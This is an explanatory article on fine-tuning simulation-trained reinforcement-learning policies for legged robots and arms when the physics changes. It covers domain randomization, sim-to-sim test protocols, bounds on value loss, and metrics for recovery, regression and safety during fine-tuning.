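# Fine-tuning simulation-trained reinforcement-learning policies when the dynamics change

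## Simulation-trained policies and the changed dynamics they meet

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In robotics, most of the trials happen in a physics simulator, where falls don't damage the robot. The training produces a policy, here a neural network that maps the robot's observations to actions. Because simulators only approximate physics, a policy that walks well in simulation often walks badly on the real robot. Engineers can then fine-tune the policy by continuing to train it on the real robot. This often restores the lost performance, but it sometimes makes the policy worse than before, and many robotics researchers have recently been studying why.

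For example, a four-legged robot may learn to walk in a simulator on firm, level ground and then have to walk on a real, slippery floor.

### The robot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of the robot's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s (joint angles, body tilt, velocities), a set of actions a (such as target joint angles), and a reward r(s, a) for each step, which might be high when the robot moves forward and stays upright. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after the robot takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

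The slippery floor changes only one of these items, the transition probabilities. The body, the available actions and the reward stay the same, but a backward push of the hind leg that used to move the body forward now just slides the foot. This kind of change is called a dynamics shift. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) models it as two MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. Between a simulator and a physical robot, it is usually called the sim-to-real gap, which also includes any difference between simulated and real sensors. The target environment is where the policy ends up, here the slippery floor. Researchers often use a second, altered simulator in its place.

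Training aims to maximize the expected return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. As a rule of thumb, the discounted sum covers about 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 steps here, or about three seconds of walking for a robot that picks 33 actions a second.

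The value V(s) is the expected return if the robot starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both depend on the dynamics as well as the policy. Nobody can calculate them exactly for a real floor, so most algorithms train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate them. The critic of the robot on the slippery floor was trained on firm ground, where a long, fast stride earned high returns, so its estimates for that stride stay high until new data correct them.

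### On-policy and off-policy learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the best-known on-policy algorithm, meaning that it learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. In each round, the policy collects a batch of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For every action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the learned value function predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and discards the batch after the update. The main risk is too large an update, because the batch describes only the policy that generated it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) limits this risk by clipping the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1+ε for an action with a positive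 advantage, or falls below 1−ε for one with a negative advantage, moving it further in that direction does not improve the objective. Here ε is a small constant.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) keeps its data. Every transition goes into a replay buffer, and each update draws a random sample from that store, including steps that much older versions of the policy took. Hence "off-policy". Old data remain usable because the critic's training target needs only a single transition, whichever policy produced it:

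y = r + γQ̄(s′, a′)

Here a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′, and Q̄ is the target network, a slow-moving copy of the critic that keeps the target from changing sharply with every update. The critic moves Q(s, a) towards y by reducing their squared error, and the policy shifts towards actions with a high Q. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, so that the robot keeps trying variations. The policy learns about the world only through the critic, so a critic that is wrong about the new floor will mislead it.

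PPO needs a lot of data, but this hardly matters in a simulator. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes PPO on massively parallel simulators as a successful recipe, especially for walking. On a physical robot, each transition takes real time, and according to the paper, off-policy methods often need ten times less data. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck using about 100 million simulated samples, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster. Collecting that many samples on one real arm, at their 25 actions a second, would have taken more than 46 days without a pause.

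### What domain randomization covers

The usual precaution against a dynamics shift is to train on many dynamics at once. Let μ stand for a list of simulator settings such as masses, friction and motor delay, and let J(π, μ) be the expected return of policy π in a simulator with those settings. Ordinary training maximizes J for one fixed μ. Domain randomization maximizes the average over a distribution ρ of settings:

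maximize over π: E_{μ∼ρ} J(π, μ)

In practice, the simulator draws a new μ at the start of each episode. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters this way, including the mass of every link of the arm, the friction of the puck and the height of the table. More recently, *M3imic* (2026), which describes a whole-body robot controller, lists ground friction coefficients from 0.1 to 1.6 and random shoves of up to half a metre per second.

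A robot with that training has walked many times on floors with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but never on one with a coefficient of 0.05. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states the method's underlying assumption that the real world falls within the training range. A wider range would cover more floors, but according to *Phys2Real* (2025), randomized policies often settle into averaged behaviour that is more robust but performs less well. The walking robot might then shuffle cautiously even on firm ground where it could have trotted.

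Randomization cannot cover every difference between simulation and reality, because it only varies the parameters of one physics engine. The engine's built-in assumptions, such as rigid contact, may themselves be false, as *World Models* (2026) points out. No friction coefficient will let a foot sink into a rigid floor. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* with a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1. On carpet, its soft rubber feet deformed in ways that did not match the simulation. On a memory-foam mattress four centimetres thick, they sank in, so the gait had to change considerably to clear the surface.

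A randomized policy can sometimes cope with physics that its simulator did not model. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps, which they had not simulated, to the underside of their puck. The arm still succeeded in 91% of attempts, against 89% without the packet. Their friction range, 0.1 to 5, was perhaps broad enough to cover the packet's effect, but one can find out whether a range is broad enough only by testing the policy.

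### Keeping the weights or changing them

Zero-shot transfer means deploying the simulation-trained policy unchanged in the target environment. The return or success rate it achieves there is its zero-shot performance, which serves as the baseline for later comparisons. Recovery means regaining performance lost to the shift in dynamics, and regression means falling below the baseline.

A policy can also adapt while its weights stay frozen. If the robot slips, its last few observations and actions show that the legs moved as commanded but the body did not follow. A network with memory, trained on many simulated floors, can respond to that pattern with a gait suited to low friction. Peng and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary of the past from step to step. Rapid motor adaptation (RMA), a later method for legged robots, trains a separate module to compress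 recent history into a description of the current conditions. This kind of adaptation is quick and needs no training on the real robot. However, different physical settings can produce the same recent motion, and *Physical AI* (2026) notes that no module can then reliably tell them apart.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. The robot collects transitions on the new floor, and the learning algorithm updates policy and critic with them.

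Smith and colleagues compared these options in a setup almost identical to the running example. They pre-trained walking policies in simulation on flat ground, randomizing mass, inertia, motor strength, friction and latency. They then tested the policies in three other simulated settings: flat ground much like the training ground, rugged terrain, and a slippery surface with a friction coefficient far below the training range. They used ten versions of each setting, with different physical parameters. On the familiar ground, RMA did well, as did a second method that searched among behaviours learned in training for the one that worked best. Both did much worse on the rugged and slippery terrain. RMA could not improve because more data do not change its weights, and the search method settled on a mediocre gait because none of the behaviours it had learned was suitable. Fine-tuning also failed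 at first on the unfamiliar terrain, but improved with more data until the robot walked well.

That is a reasonable argument for changing the weights when the dynamics shift a lot, but a weaker one when the shift is small, because methods that keep the weights frozen already performed well there without the risks of further training.

### A bound on the damage

One might hope to calculate in advance how much a given shift will cost. There is a classical result of this kind, and Hemo and colleagues state it for a simulator and a real environment that differ only in their transitions. For any fixed policy π,

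(1−γ)² · E|V_real(s) − V_sim(s)| ≤ γ · R_max · E‖P_real(s, a) − P_sim(s, a)‖₁

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and the smallest is 0. The averages are over the states the policy visits (and, on the right, the actions it takes) in the real environment in the long run. The double bars denote the L1 difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all possible next states. It is 0 when the transition probabilities are identical and 2 when they share no possible next states.

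With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 100, and dividing by (1−γ)² multiplies the right-hand side by 10,000. An average difference of 0.001 therefore allows a value gap of 9.9, about a tenth of the maximum value, and a difference of 0.02 allows a gap of 198, nearly twice the largest possible loss.

Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the standard argument adds more misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. They derive the tightest possible bound under the stricter condition that the difference stays below a limit in every state, not just on average. For differences of 0.001 and 0.02, the bound is about 4.7 and 49.7, respectively.

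So the policy can still lose half its value, and the example they use to prove it fits the robot. Suppose there are two states: "walking", which gives a reward of 1 per step, and "fallen", which gives no reward and is permanent. On firm ground the robot never falls. On the slippery floor it falls with probability 0.01 per step, an L1 difference of 0.02, and its value drops from 100 to about 50. This loss is unsurprising, because at 33 actions a second the robot stays up for only three seconds on average.

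The L1 difference is also 0.02 for a floor on which a foot lands a centimetre further left on one step in a hundred, with no other effect. This is because the L1 difference measures how much probability moves, but not where it moves. The problem is worse for physics simulators, because many of them are deterministic. If two deterministic simulators place the foot even slightly apart, their transition distributions don't overlap. The difference then takes its maximum value of 2, and the classical bound is 19,800 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

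The bound also doesn't cover learning, because it compares one fixed policy in two environments. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy for the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real environment by at most twice their bound, so fine-tuning the simulator's best policy can gain no more than that. Experiments are needed to determine whether fine-tuning achieves this gain or loses more performance along the way.

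### Early experiments, 2017 to 2021

In older work that later studies still build on, Peng and colleagues argued for training with randomized dynamics and no fine-tuning. Their recurrent policy succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts on the real arm, while a policy trained without randomization failed all ten of its attempts. The two policies also differed in memory, so randomization does not explain the whole gap. A memoryless network trained with randomization reached 67%. Success on the real arm fell to 29% when the team stopped varying a seemingly minor factor, the time between actions.

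A year later, *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) combined randomization with fine-tuning. A robot arm tilted a maze to roll a marble to the centre, taking 4.3 steps a second. Learning from scratch on the real maze took about 3.5 million steps (nine days). A policy trained in an unrandomized simulator needed at least 220,000 steps (14 hours) of fine-tuning and still failed occasionally, whereas one trained with randomization needed about 55,000 (3.5 hours). The team also had to rewrite its on-policy algorithm, which paused the simulation during each update, because a real marble keeps rolling.

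In *Never Stop Learning* (2020), Julian, Swanson and colleagues pre-trained a grasping policy on 580,000 grasps and then fine-tuned it on a real robot. They changed the lighting, the background, the objects or the gripper, so only some of the changes were physical. With the gripper shifted sideways by ten centimetres, success rose from 43% to 98% after 800 new grasps. With a gripper one centimetre longer, the original policy succeeded 75% of the time. Fine-tuning on 25 grasps raised this to 93%, but fine-tuning on 200 grasps lowered it to 51%, and 800 grasps gave 69%. In a separate run with the shifted gripper, success climbed until about 500,000 updates, then collapsed below its starting level and did not recover. Julian and colleagues attributed this to overfitting on a small dataset, with no evaluation during training to show when to stop.

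Smith and colleagues then fine-tuned policies in the real world, using a second learned policy to stand the robot up after every fall. On each surface, the robot first collected 5,000 samples, about two and a half minutes of motion, with the unchanged walking policy. It learned to pace steadily forwards and backwards in under two hours on a lawn, and to side-step in under two and a half hours on each of carpet, a doormat and memory foam. Fine-tuning improved every skill on every surface, but most of the policies had performed so poorly at first that it could hardly have made them worse. Indoors, the robot had initially twitched violently and fallen before finishing the movement.

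## How test environments are altered after pre-training

Fine-tuning on a real robot takes hours, and nobody can repeat it exactly, because batteries drain, motors warm up and carpets wear. Many researchers therefore train a policy in one simulator, alter the physics, and treat the altered simulator as the real world. In these sim-to-sim tests, the researchers know exactly what changed, and their choice of change has a large effect on the scores.

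### The protocol step by step

Call the original simulator A and the altered one B. A complete test has six steps:

1. Train the policy in A until its return stops improving.
2. Save the policy, along with the critic if the algorithm uses one. All fine-tuning runs start from this checkpoint.
3. Alter the physics to make B. For the walking robot, this might mean lowering the floor's friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.05 and leaving everything else alone.
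4. Run the checkpoint in B for many episodes without any learning, to measure its zero-shot performance.
5. Fine-tune it in B on a fixed budget of transitions, as if each one cost time on a real robot.
6. Train two reference policies in B, one from scratch on the same budget and one with as much data as it can use.

The other numbers are hard to interpret without the last step. Suppose the robot earns a return of 3,000 in A, 1,200 on arrival in B and 2,100 after fine-tuning, which is still 900 below its score in A. If a policy with unlimited data in B reaches only 2,400, the slippery floor itself accounts for 600 of those 900. If a policy trained from scratch also reaches 2,100 on the same budget, the pre-training in A did not improve the final return.

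Hemo and colleagues compare five ways of fine-tuning a pre-trained policy, but include neither reference baseline. Van Baar and colleagues did train a policy from scratch on their real maze, so they could tell that pre-training had saved more than eight days.

For fine-tuning on target data alone, Hemo and colleagues allow 100,000 steps for Walker2D, a two-legged figure that walks in a vertical plane, and 200,000 for Ant, a four-legged one. Both are standard tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo. Walker2D takes 125 actions per simulated second and Ant takes 20, so the budgets equal about 13 minutes of motion for Walker2D and 2 hours 47 minutes for Ant.

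B must also lie outside the range of physics that the training in A randomized. Otherwise the test shows only whether the randomization worked.

### What researchers change

Physical parameters such as gravity, friction, mass and damping are the easiest to alter, because each is usually one number in a configuration file. In a task where a robot arm strikes a puck, Hemo and colleagues change only the puck's damping, from 0.24 in the simulator to 0.2 in the stand-in for reality. Most of their other tests change several parameters together. The direction of gravity is a common choice. Tilting gravity by 8° over a level floor has the same effect as putting the robot on a slope with a 14% gradient.

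Researchers can also change the shape of the simulated body. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shrinks Ant's two front legs and resizes the torso of Hopper, a one-legged jumping figure. Such a change usually also changes mass, because MuJoCo by default computes the mass of each body part from its volume.

Researchers imitate a failed actuator in at least two ways. Qiao and colleagues restrict a joint's range of motion. They reduce the range of the back thigh on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure, from about 90° to less than 1°. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) instead override the policy's commands, setting one joint's command to zero at every step on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Their policy commands changes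 in joint position, so a zero holds the joint in place. If the policy commanded torques, zeroing the command would leave the joint limp rather than locked.

Sensor noise is part of the sim-to-real gap, but it is not strictly a dynamics shift because it corrupts the policy's observations without changing the physics. Longhini and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to ANYmal's observations.

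Other tests disturb the robot at every step. Qiao and colleagues choose these disturbances adversarially. After each action, they search a small neighbourhood of the resulting state for the state with the lowest estimated value and put the robot there. This is harsher than random noise of the same size because they choose each disturbance to exploit a weakness in the policy.

Finally, B can run on a different physics engine, as when a policy moves from the simulation package MuJoCo Playground to Brax. Even with the same masses and friction coefficients, two engines may compute a foot's contact with the floor differently.

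### Graded shifts, and which side to alter

Many studies grade the shift, to see at what point a method fails. Hemo and colleagues use three levels:

| Task and altered side | Parameter | Value on the unaltered side | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, target altered | Foot friction | 1.9 | 2.85 | 3.8 | 4.75 |
| | Gravity tilt | 0° | 4° | 6° | 8° |
| Hopper, simulator altered | Torso length | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
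| | Floor friction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| | Gravity (m/s²) | 9.81 | 8.82 | 7.84 | 6.86 |
| Ant, simulator altered | Offset of the torso's centre of mass | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| | Ankle motor gear | 150 | 145 | 140 | 130 |
| | Floor friction | 1.0 | 1.375 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| | Gravity tilt | 0° | −2.5° | −5° | −30° |

The labels "small", "medium" and "large" rank the shifts within one task but are not comparable across tasks. Walker2D's friction rises in equal steps, to 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the original. Ant's tilt jumps from 5° to 30°, where half of gravity's pull acts along the floor. Only gravity changes between Hopper's small and medium levels. Hemo and colleagues' algorithm learns how much weight to give simulated data. Across the three levels, the average weight fell from 0.37 to 0.08 on Ant, but only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Walker2D.

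Which of the two environments changes also affects how results can be compared. For Walker2D, the simulator stays at 0° and 1.9 while the target moves away from it. The same pre-trained policy can therefore be used at all three levels, but the task changes. If the tilt makes the figure walk uphill, even a perfect policy will probably cover less ground per step at 8° than at 4°. If it makes the figure walk downhill, the best possible return may rise. A lower score at 8° therefore need not mean that fine-tuning worked less well there. One can still compare two methods at the same level, but comparing levels requires knowing the best attainable return at each, which the reference policy with unlimited data estimates.

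For Hopper and Ant, the target keeps its standard physics and the simulator's physics change. The best attainable return is the same at every level, so the final scores are directly comparable. However, each level needs its own pre-trained policy, and those policies may differ in quality before transfer. An Ant that learned to walk under gravity tilted by 30° may have walked badly even in the simulator where it was trained. A low zero-shot score could then reflect poor pre-training as much as the shift, so it should be reported alongside the checkpoint's return in its own simulator.

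It is easy to lose track of whether the simulator or the target environment was altered. In a further experiment on Humanoid, a two-legged figure with arms, Hemo and colleagues estimate the value of a fixed policy. In their text, the target has normal gravity and the simulator is altered, whereas in their parameter table, the simulator has normal gravity and the target has gravity of about 8.5 m/s², tilted by 21°. The gap is the same size in both descriptions, but the true values that the method has to estimate differ.

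Changing several parameters together can also make it harder to tell how far the simulator's behaviour is from the target's. In a separate robustness experiment on Walker2D, the simulator's joint damping rises from 1 to 2 between the small and large levels, while its joint friction falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Both resist motion, so the two changes partly offset each other, and the joints' behaviour may not move steadily away from the target's even though the parameters do.

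### Robustness without fine-tuning

Some experiments stop after the fourth step of the protocol. Qiao and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns only from a fixed dataset. They combine about a million transitions from a defective robot with a much smaller dataset from an intact one. Then they test the finished policy on the intact robot, first with normal physics and then with easy, medium and hard perturbations. Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert.

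On HalfCheetah, with expert data from the robot with the seized thigh, DROCO's score fell 19.3%, from 67.4 under normal physics to 54.4 under the easy kinematic perturbation, which restricts joint movement. Two earlier methods, IGDF and OTDF, each lost more than half their score. OTDF scored higher than DROCO under normal physics, at 79.6, but fell below 40 under the perturbation, so a comparison under normal physics alone would have favored the less robust policy.

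DROCO had an advantage because its training data already came from a robot with a similar defect. Under the easy change of body shape, which those data did not contain, it lost 42.1%. Qiao and colleagues say the missing data are probably the reason. However, an "easy" change of shape is not necessarily as mild as an "easy" joint restriction.

The amount of target data also mattered a great deal. Qiao and colleagues trained one IGDF policy on Hopper with the full target dataset and another with a tenth of it. The easy change of body shape lowered the first policy's score by 21.8% and the second's by 66.9%. They attribute the larger drop to overfitting, in which a policy trained on few transitions adapts to peculiarities of its dataset.

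None of these policies learned anything after the perturbation, so the results concern robustness rather than recovery. The ANYmal experiment gives a reason to doubt that a policy which loses little performance when first tested in the altered environment will also fine-tune well.

### A quadruped with one locked joint

In that experiment, the robot has to walk to any one of four goals within 200 steps. Longhini and colleagues first trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several stages, to imitate four expert policies, one for each goal. They then fine-tuned it indirectly, keeping it frozen and using reinforcement learning to train a second network to choose its input noise. One version rewarded only the task, while another added a bonus for keeping the robot's behaviour diverse, so that it would not forget how to reach some of the goals.

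| Success rate | Normal robot | One joint locked | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 41% | 5% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned for the task only | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with the diversity bonus | 97% | 69% | 96% |

With the joint locked, the policy performed very poorly zero-shot but almost perfectly after fine-tuning. The figures for this case do not include a measure of variation between training runs.

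Only 36 percentage points of the rise from 5% to 98% are recovery from the locked joint, because the imitation policy was mediocre even before the joint was locked. The rest of the gain is skill that the policy never had. Comparing the fine-tuned policies with and without the fault, 98% against 100%, is more informative.

Even that comparison makes the result look better than it is. The policy fine-tuned for the task alone always walked to the same goal, with or without the fault. Reaching any goal counts as a success, so a robot with a bad leg can avoid the directions in which the leg is a problem. The policy with the diversity bonus kept trying all four goals, and with the locked joint it reached them 98%, 92%, 79% and 2% of the time. The fault had made one direction nearly impossible for it, which the other policy's 98% success rate does not show.

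### Choosing perturbations after seeing the results

In addition to the joint they locked in their experiment, Longhini and colleagues tried locking the second joint of the leg. The robot fell immediately, so they excluded such harsher faults. They explain that their method preserves varied behaviour, and a robot that always falls has none to preserve. This is reasonable, but it limits the experiment to faults that the pre-trained policy can survive for a while. The experiment doesn't test fine-tuning on a robot that falls at once, which is the problem Smith and colleagues faced with their real quadruped indoors.

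Hemo and colleagues, by contrast, cut Ant's motor strength in the target environment to 30% of the default for their robustness experiment, because they had noticed that weak motors made the mismatch between simulator and target more damaging. This choice is also understandable, since a test can't show which methods handle the mismatch better if the mismatch does no harm. But the result applies to an unusually weak robot, and simulator error presumably does less harm on a normal Ant.

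Both papers disclose what they did. It would be worse if an experimenter tried ten shifts and reported only the three on which the new method wins, because some of those wins would be luck. Experimenters could avoid most of this problem by fixing the list of shifts before the final comparison and reporting the results for all of them. Qiao and colleagues come closer to this by taking their three levels from ODRL, an existing benchmark for changed dynamics, so they didn't tailor the levels to their own method.

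### Changes in the middle of an episode

The locked joint and the altered parameters apply throughout each episode. In the real world, changes often happen partway through a task. A robot may walk off a tiled floor onto a carpet, or a motor may fail when the robot is halfway across a room.

When the dynamics change partway through an episode, the timing of the change affects the score. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step on firm ground and falls as soon as it meets a slippery floor. If the floor turns slippery at step 500 of 1,000, the policy scores 500, so its performance seems to have halved even though it earned nothing on the new floor. The experimenter needs to report when the change came and count the return from that moment on.

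Changing the floor partway through a test also affects learning. The robot's joint angles and velocities no longer determine the probabilities of what happens next, because they don't show which floor the robot is on. If the replay buffer mixes transitions from both floors without labels, the critic learns an average that is wrong for both. A network with memory can in principle use the slip to tell the floors apart. A test in which the new physics applies from the start doesn't require this ability, so success there is weak evidence that a policy can handle sudden failures.

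### Wrong parameters and wrong structure

A simulator can be wrong because a number in it is wrong, or because its equations leave something out. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, by Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), makes the difference precise. A physics engine computes a robot's motion from an equation of roughly this form:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_motor

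Here q stands for the joint positions, q̇ for their velocities and q̈ for their accelerations. M describes the robot's inertia, C the forces that arise from its own motion, and G gravity, while the two τ terms are the torques from contact with the ground and from the motors. Changing a mass or a friction coefficient changes some of these terms a little. Cha and colleagues write each term as its original value plus a deviation, and move all the deviations to the right-hand side:

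M̄(q)q̈ + C̄(q, q̇) + Ḡ(q) + τ̄_contact = τ_input + τ_DR(s; p)

The bars mark the original values, and τ_input is the torque the controller commands. Changing the parameters to p therefore has the same effect as keeping the original simulator and adding a torque τ_DR that depends on the robot's state s. Varying p produces a family of such torques, but the simulator's equations limit which torques it contains, and the error of a real robot may lie outside it.

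Suppose, for example, that a gearbox resists motion with a constant 0.5 newton-metres at any speed, while the simulator only has friction proportional to speed. If the coefficient is set so that the friction is right at 1 radian per second, the simulated friction at 0.1 radians per second is 0.05 newton-metres, a tenth of the true value. Changing the coefficient only changes the speed at which the friction is right. Cha and colleagues list real effects that simplified motor models miss in this way, such as friction that varies with speed in a more complicated way (Stribeck friction) and motor torque that ripples with the rotor's position. They add that many simulators don't let the user change the softness of contacts during training.

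Most sim-to-sim tests create the test environment by changing the training simulator's parameters, which limits what they can show. Some setting of the training simulator then reproduces the test environment exactly, so a method that only searches for the right parameters could in principle close the gap completely. The simulator may have no setting that reproduces a real robot's dynamics.

Cha and colleagues go beyond parameter changes by adding a torque generated by a small neural network with random weights. They draw new weights at the start of each training episode, and at every step the network adds a torque that depends on the robot's state, up to a fixed limit. They use this method to train robust policies, but it could also be used to build a test environment. Drawing one network and keeping it fixed would give B an error that A's parameters generally could not reproduce.

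### Do simulated results predict real ones?

A direct test would fine-tune a set of policies both in B and on the robot, then correlate the gains and losses from fine-tuning. Zero-shot scores aren't enough, because the same checkpoint could walk best in both settings even if further training would ruin different checkpoints in each. The set also has to be fairly large, because two rankings of only three methods would match by chance one time in six.

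The fine-tuning experiments of Hemo and colleagues and of Longhini and colleagues took place entirely in simulation, as did the robustness tests of Qiao and colleagues, so their results cannot be compared with results on real robots. Cha and colleagues report that policies trained with their random torques outperformed existing methods both in altered simulators and on TOCABI, a 180-centimetre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. This agreement between simulation and reality is encouraging, but these policies transferred without fine-tuning.

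Older work by Smith and colleagues comes closest to testing whether fine-tuning results in altered simulations carry over to the real world. Their policies improved with further training both on altered simulated terrain and on four real surfaces. However, the policies had little performance to lose on the real surfaces, so the work doesn't show whether regression would carry over too.

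## Measuring recovery, regression and safety

A learning curve plots the policy's return in the target environment against the number of fine-tuning episodes. Researchers often report little more than the last point of the curve, so any earlier drop in return goes unreported.

### An invented learning curve

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot's policy earns a return of 100 in the simulator where it learned to walk, and 55 on a slippery floor before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first lowers the return on the slippery floor to 20 at episode 30, then raises it back to 55 at episode 60 and to 85 at episode 150, when training stops. The return changes linearly between these points.

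Let J_A(π) be the expected return of policy π in the original simulator A, and J_B(π) its expected return in the target environment B. The pre-trained policy is π₀, the policy after n episodes is πₙ, and the final policy is π_N.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot gap | J_A(π₀) − J_B(π₀) | 45 points |
| Deepest fall below zero-shot | J_B(π₀) − minₙ J_B(πₙ) | 35 points |
| Time below zero-shot | number of episodes with J_B(πₙ) < J_B(π₀) | 59 episodes |
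| Cumulative shortfall | Σₙ max(0, J_B(π₀) − J_B(πₙ)) | 1,050 points |
| Time to recovery of a level L | first episode from which J_B(πₙ) stays at or above L | 60 for L = 55; 128 for L = 77.5 |
| Final performance | J_B(π_N) | 85 points |
| Fraction of the gap closed | (J_B(π_N) − J_B(π₀)) / (J_A(π₀) − J_B(π₀)) | 30/45, or two thirds |
| Performance retained in A | J_A(π_N) / J_A(π₀) | needs a separate test in A |

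The cumulative shortfall equals about 19 episodes' worth of return at the zero-shot level. From episode 61, the robot's return per episode is higher than it would have been with the unchanged policy, but its cumulative return doesn't catch up until episode 139. If the robot ran for only 130 episodes, its total return would have been higher without fine-tuning.

A recovery time is hard to interpret without the level L that counts as recovery. At L = 55 the policy has only regained the return it lost during fine-tuning, while at L = 77.5 it has also regained half of what it lost on the slippery floor. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar et al., 2026) measures the time until a fine-tuned policy matches its return in the original simulator. The invented run never recovers by that standard. Runs that never recover need to stay in the statistics, because averaging only the successful runs makes a method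 look faster than it is.

If a paper reported only "55 before fine-tuning, 85 after, two thirds of the gap closed", readers could not tell the invented run from one that climbed steadily from 55 to 85. The invented run would also look better than one that rose steadily to 80, even though over the 150 episodes the steadier run earns about 1,900 more points than the unchanged policy and the invented run only about 300 more.

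The fraction of the gap closed also depends on the assumption that 100 is attainable on the slippery floor. If the reference policy reaches only 90 there with unlimited data, 90 is the better ceiling, and fine-tuning has closed 30 of the 35 available points, or 86%. For some of their results, As and colleagues scale scores by the best score from any of their experiments on the same task. That ceiling is certainly attainable, but it rises whenever a new experiment scores higher.

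The fraction of the gap closed becomes erratic when the gap is small. If the zero-shot return is 98 and the ceiling is 100, a one-point drop gives −50%. Plain percentage changes are hard to interpret for many robots because their returns are negative. In their real-world jumping experiment, Daneshmand and colleagues raised the mean reward from −19 to −7 in an hour. Adding 20 to every score would change the improvement from 63% to 1,200%. The fraction of the gap closed stays the same when a constant is added to all the scores, so it suits tasks with negative returns better.

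The gap is also meaningful only if both environments use the same reward, and a real robot can't always measure every quantity available in simulation. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, dropped the terms for pelvis position and velocity from their humanoid robot's reward because the robot had no sensors that measured them directly. Daneshmand and colleagues instead used a motion-capture system to track the position and velocity of their robot's body.

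### Regression and loss of the old skill

A policy can regress in the target environment, lose skill in the environment it came from, or do both. Suppose the final policy earns 85 on the slippery floor but only 70 on firm ground, where it earned 100 before fine-tuning. It has not regressed on the slippery floor, but it has retained only 70% of its old performance on firm ground. The policy from episode 30 might do the opposite, earning only 20 on the slippery floor but still 95 on firm ground.

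Researchers often use "forgetting" for performance losses in both the target environment and the old simulator. As and colleagues use "catastrophic forgetting" for what can happen when a simulation-trained policy learns on a real robot. In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) interpret the collapse of fine-tuned policies in new environments as a sign that the policies have forgotten what they learned before. This may well be right, but a drop in the target environment doesn't prove it. Confirming it requires testing the fine-tuned policy in the old simulator again. Whether a loss there matters depends on whether the robot will return to the simulated conditions, such as firm ground.

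### Counting the harm

A return is a poor measure of safety because a robot can earn a high average return and still fall often. Separate safety measures start from a stated limit, such as "no falls" or "no contact force above 50 newtons", and count violations of it. If vₙ is the number of violations in episode n, the total during learning is

V = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N

and V/N is the rate per episode. This rate can mislead when every fall ends an episode. A robot that falls after two seconds and one that falls after 20 both have one violation per episode, but the first falls ten times as often per minute of motion. It is therefore useful to report the hours of motion as well.

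A count gives a light touch and a hard crash equal weight. Cumulative cost accounts for severity by summing a cost c(s, a) over all steps of all episodes. The cost might be the number of newtons by which a force exceeds its limit, or zero if it stays below. Some algorithms constrain this sum during optimization.

Evaluations should count interventions separately from falls. In experiments by As and colleagues, people reset the robots by hand and intervened for safety. Daneshmand and colleagues used a backup controller that took over when the robot's body tilted too far. If a robot never falls but its backup controller takes over 200 times, the backup controller is good, but the robot's own policy may be dangerous.

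To detect rare disasters, one can look at the return of the worst episode or at the tail return, which is the average over the worst fraction of episodes. Suppose a policy earns 90 in 95 out of 100 episodes and falls in the other five, earning 10 each time. Its mean return is 86, but its average over the worst 5% is 10. A cautious policy that always earns 80 has a lower mean but a tail return of 80. Measuring the tail return takes many episodes, because the worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five.

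Daneshmand and colleagues counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations together as failures while they fine-tuned trotting and jumping policies for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. For trotting, ordinary fine-tuning without a backup controller led to an average of 14.25 failures per training run, and their own method led to none. They report a zero-failure rate for their method across all runs, but their table lists an average of two failures per run for jumping, or eight over four runs.

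They also measured how jerky the robot's movements were, using the size of the change in action from one step to the next, and report how much this fell between the start and end of training. For trotting, it fell by 88.9% with their method and by 38.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. Like a final return, a comparison of start and end leaves out what happens in between, including any violent jerking.

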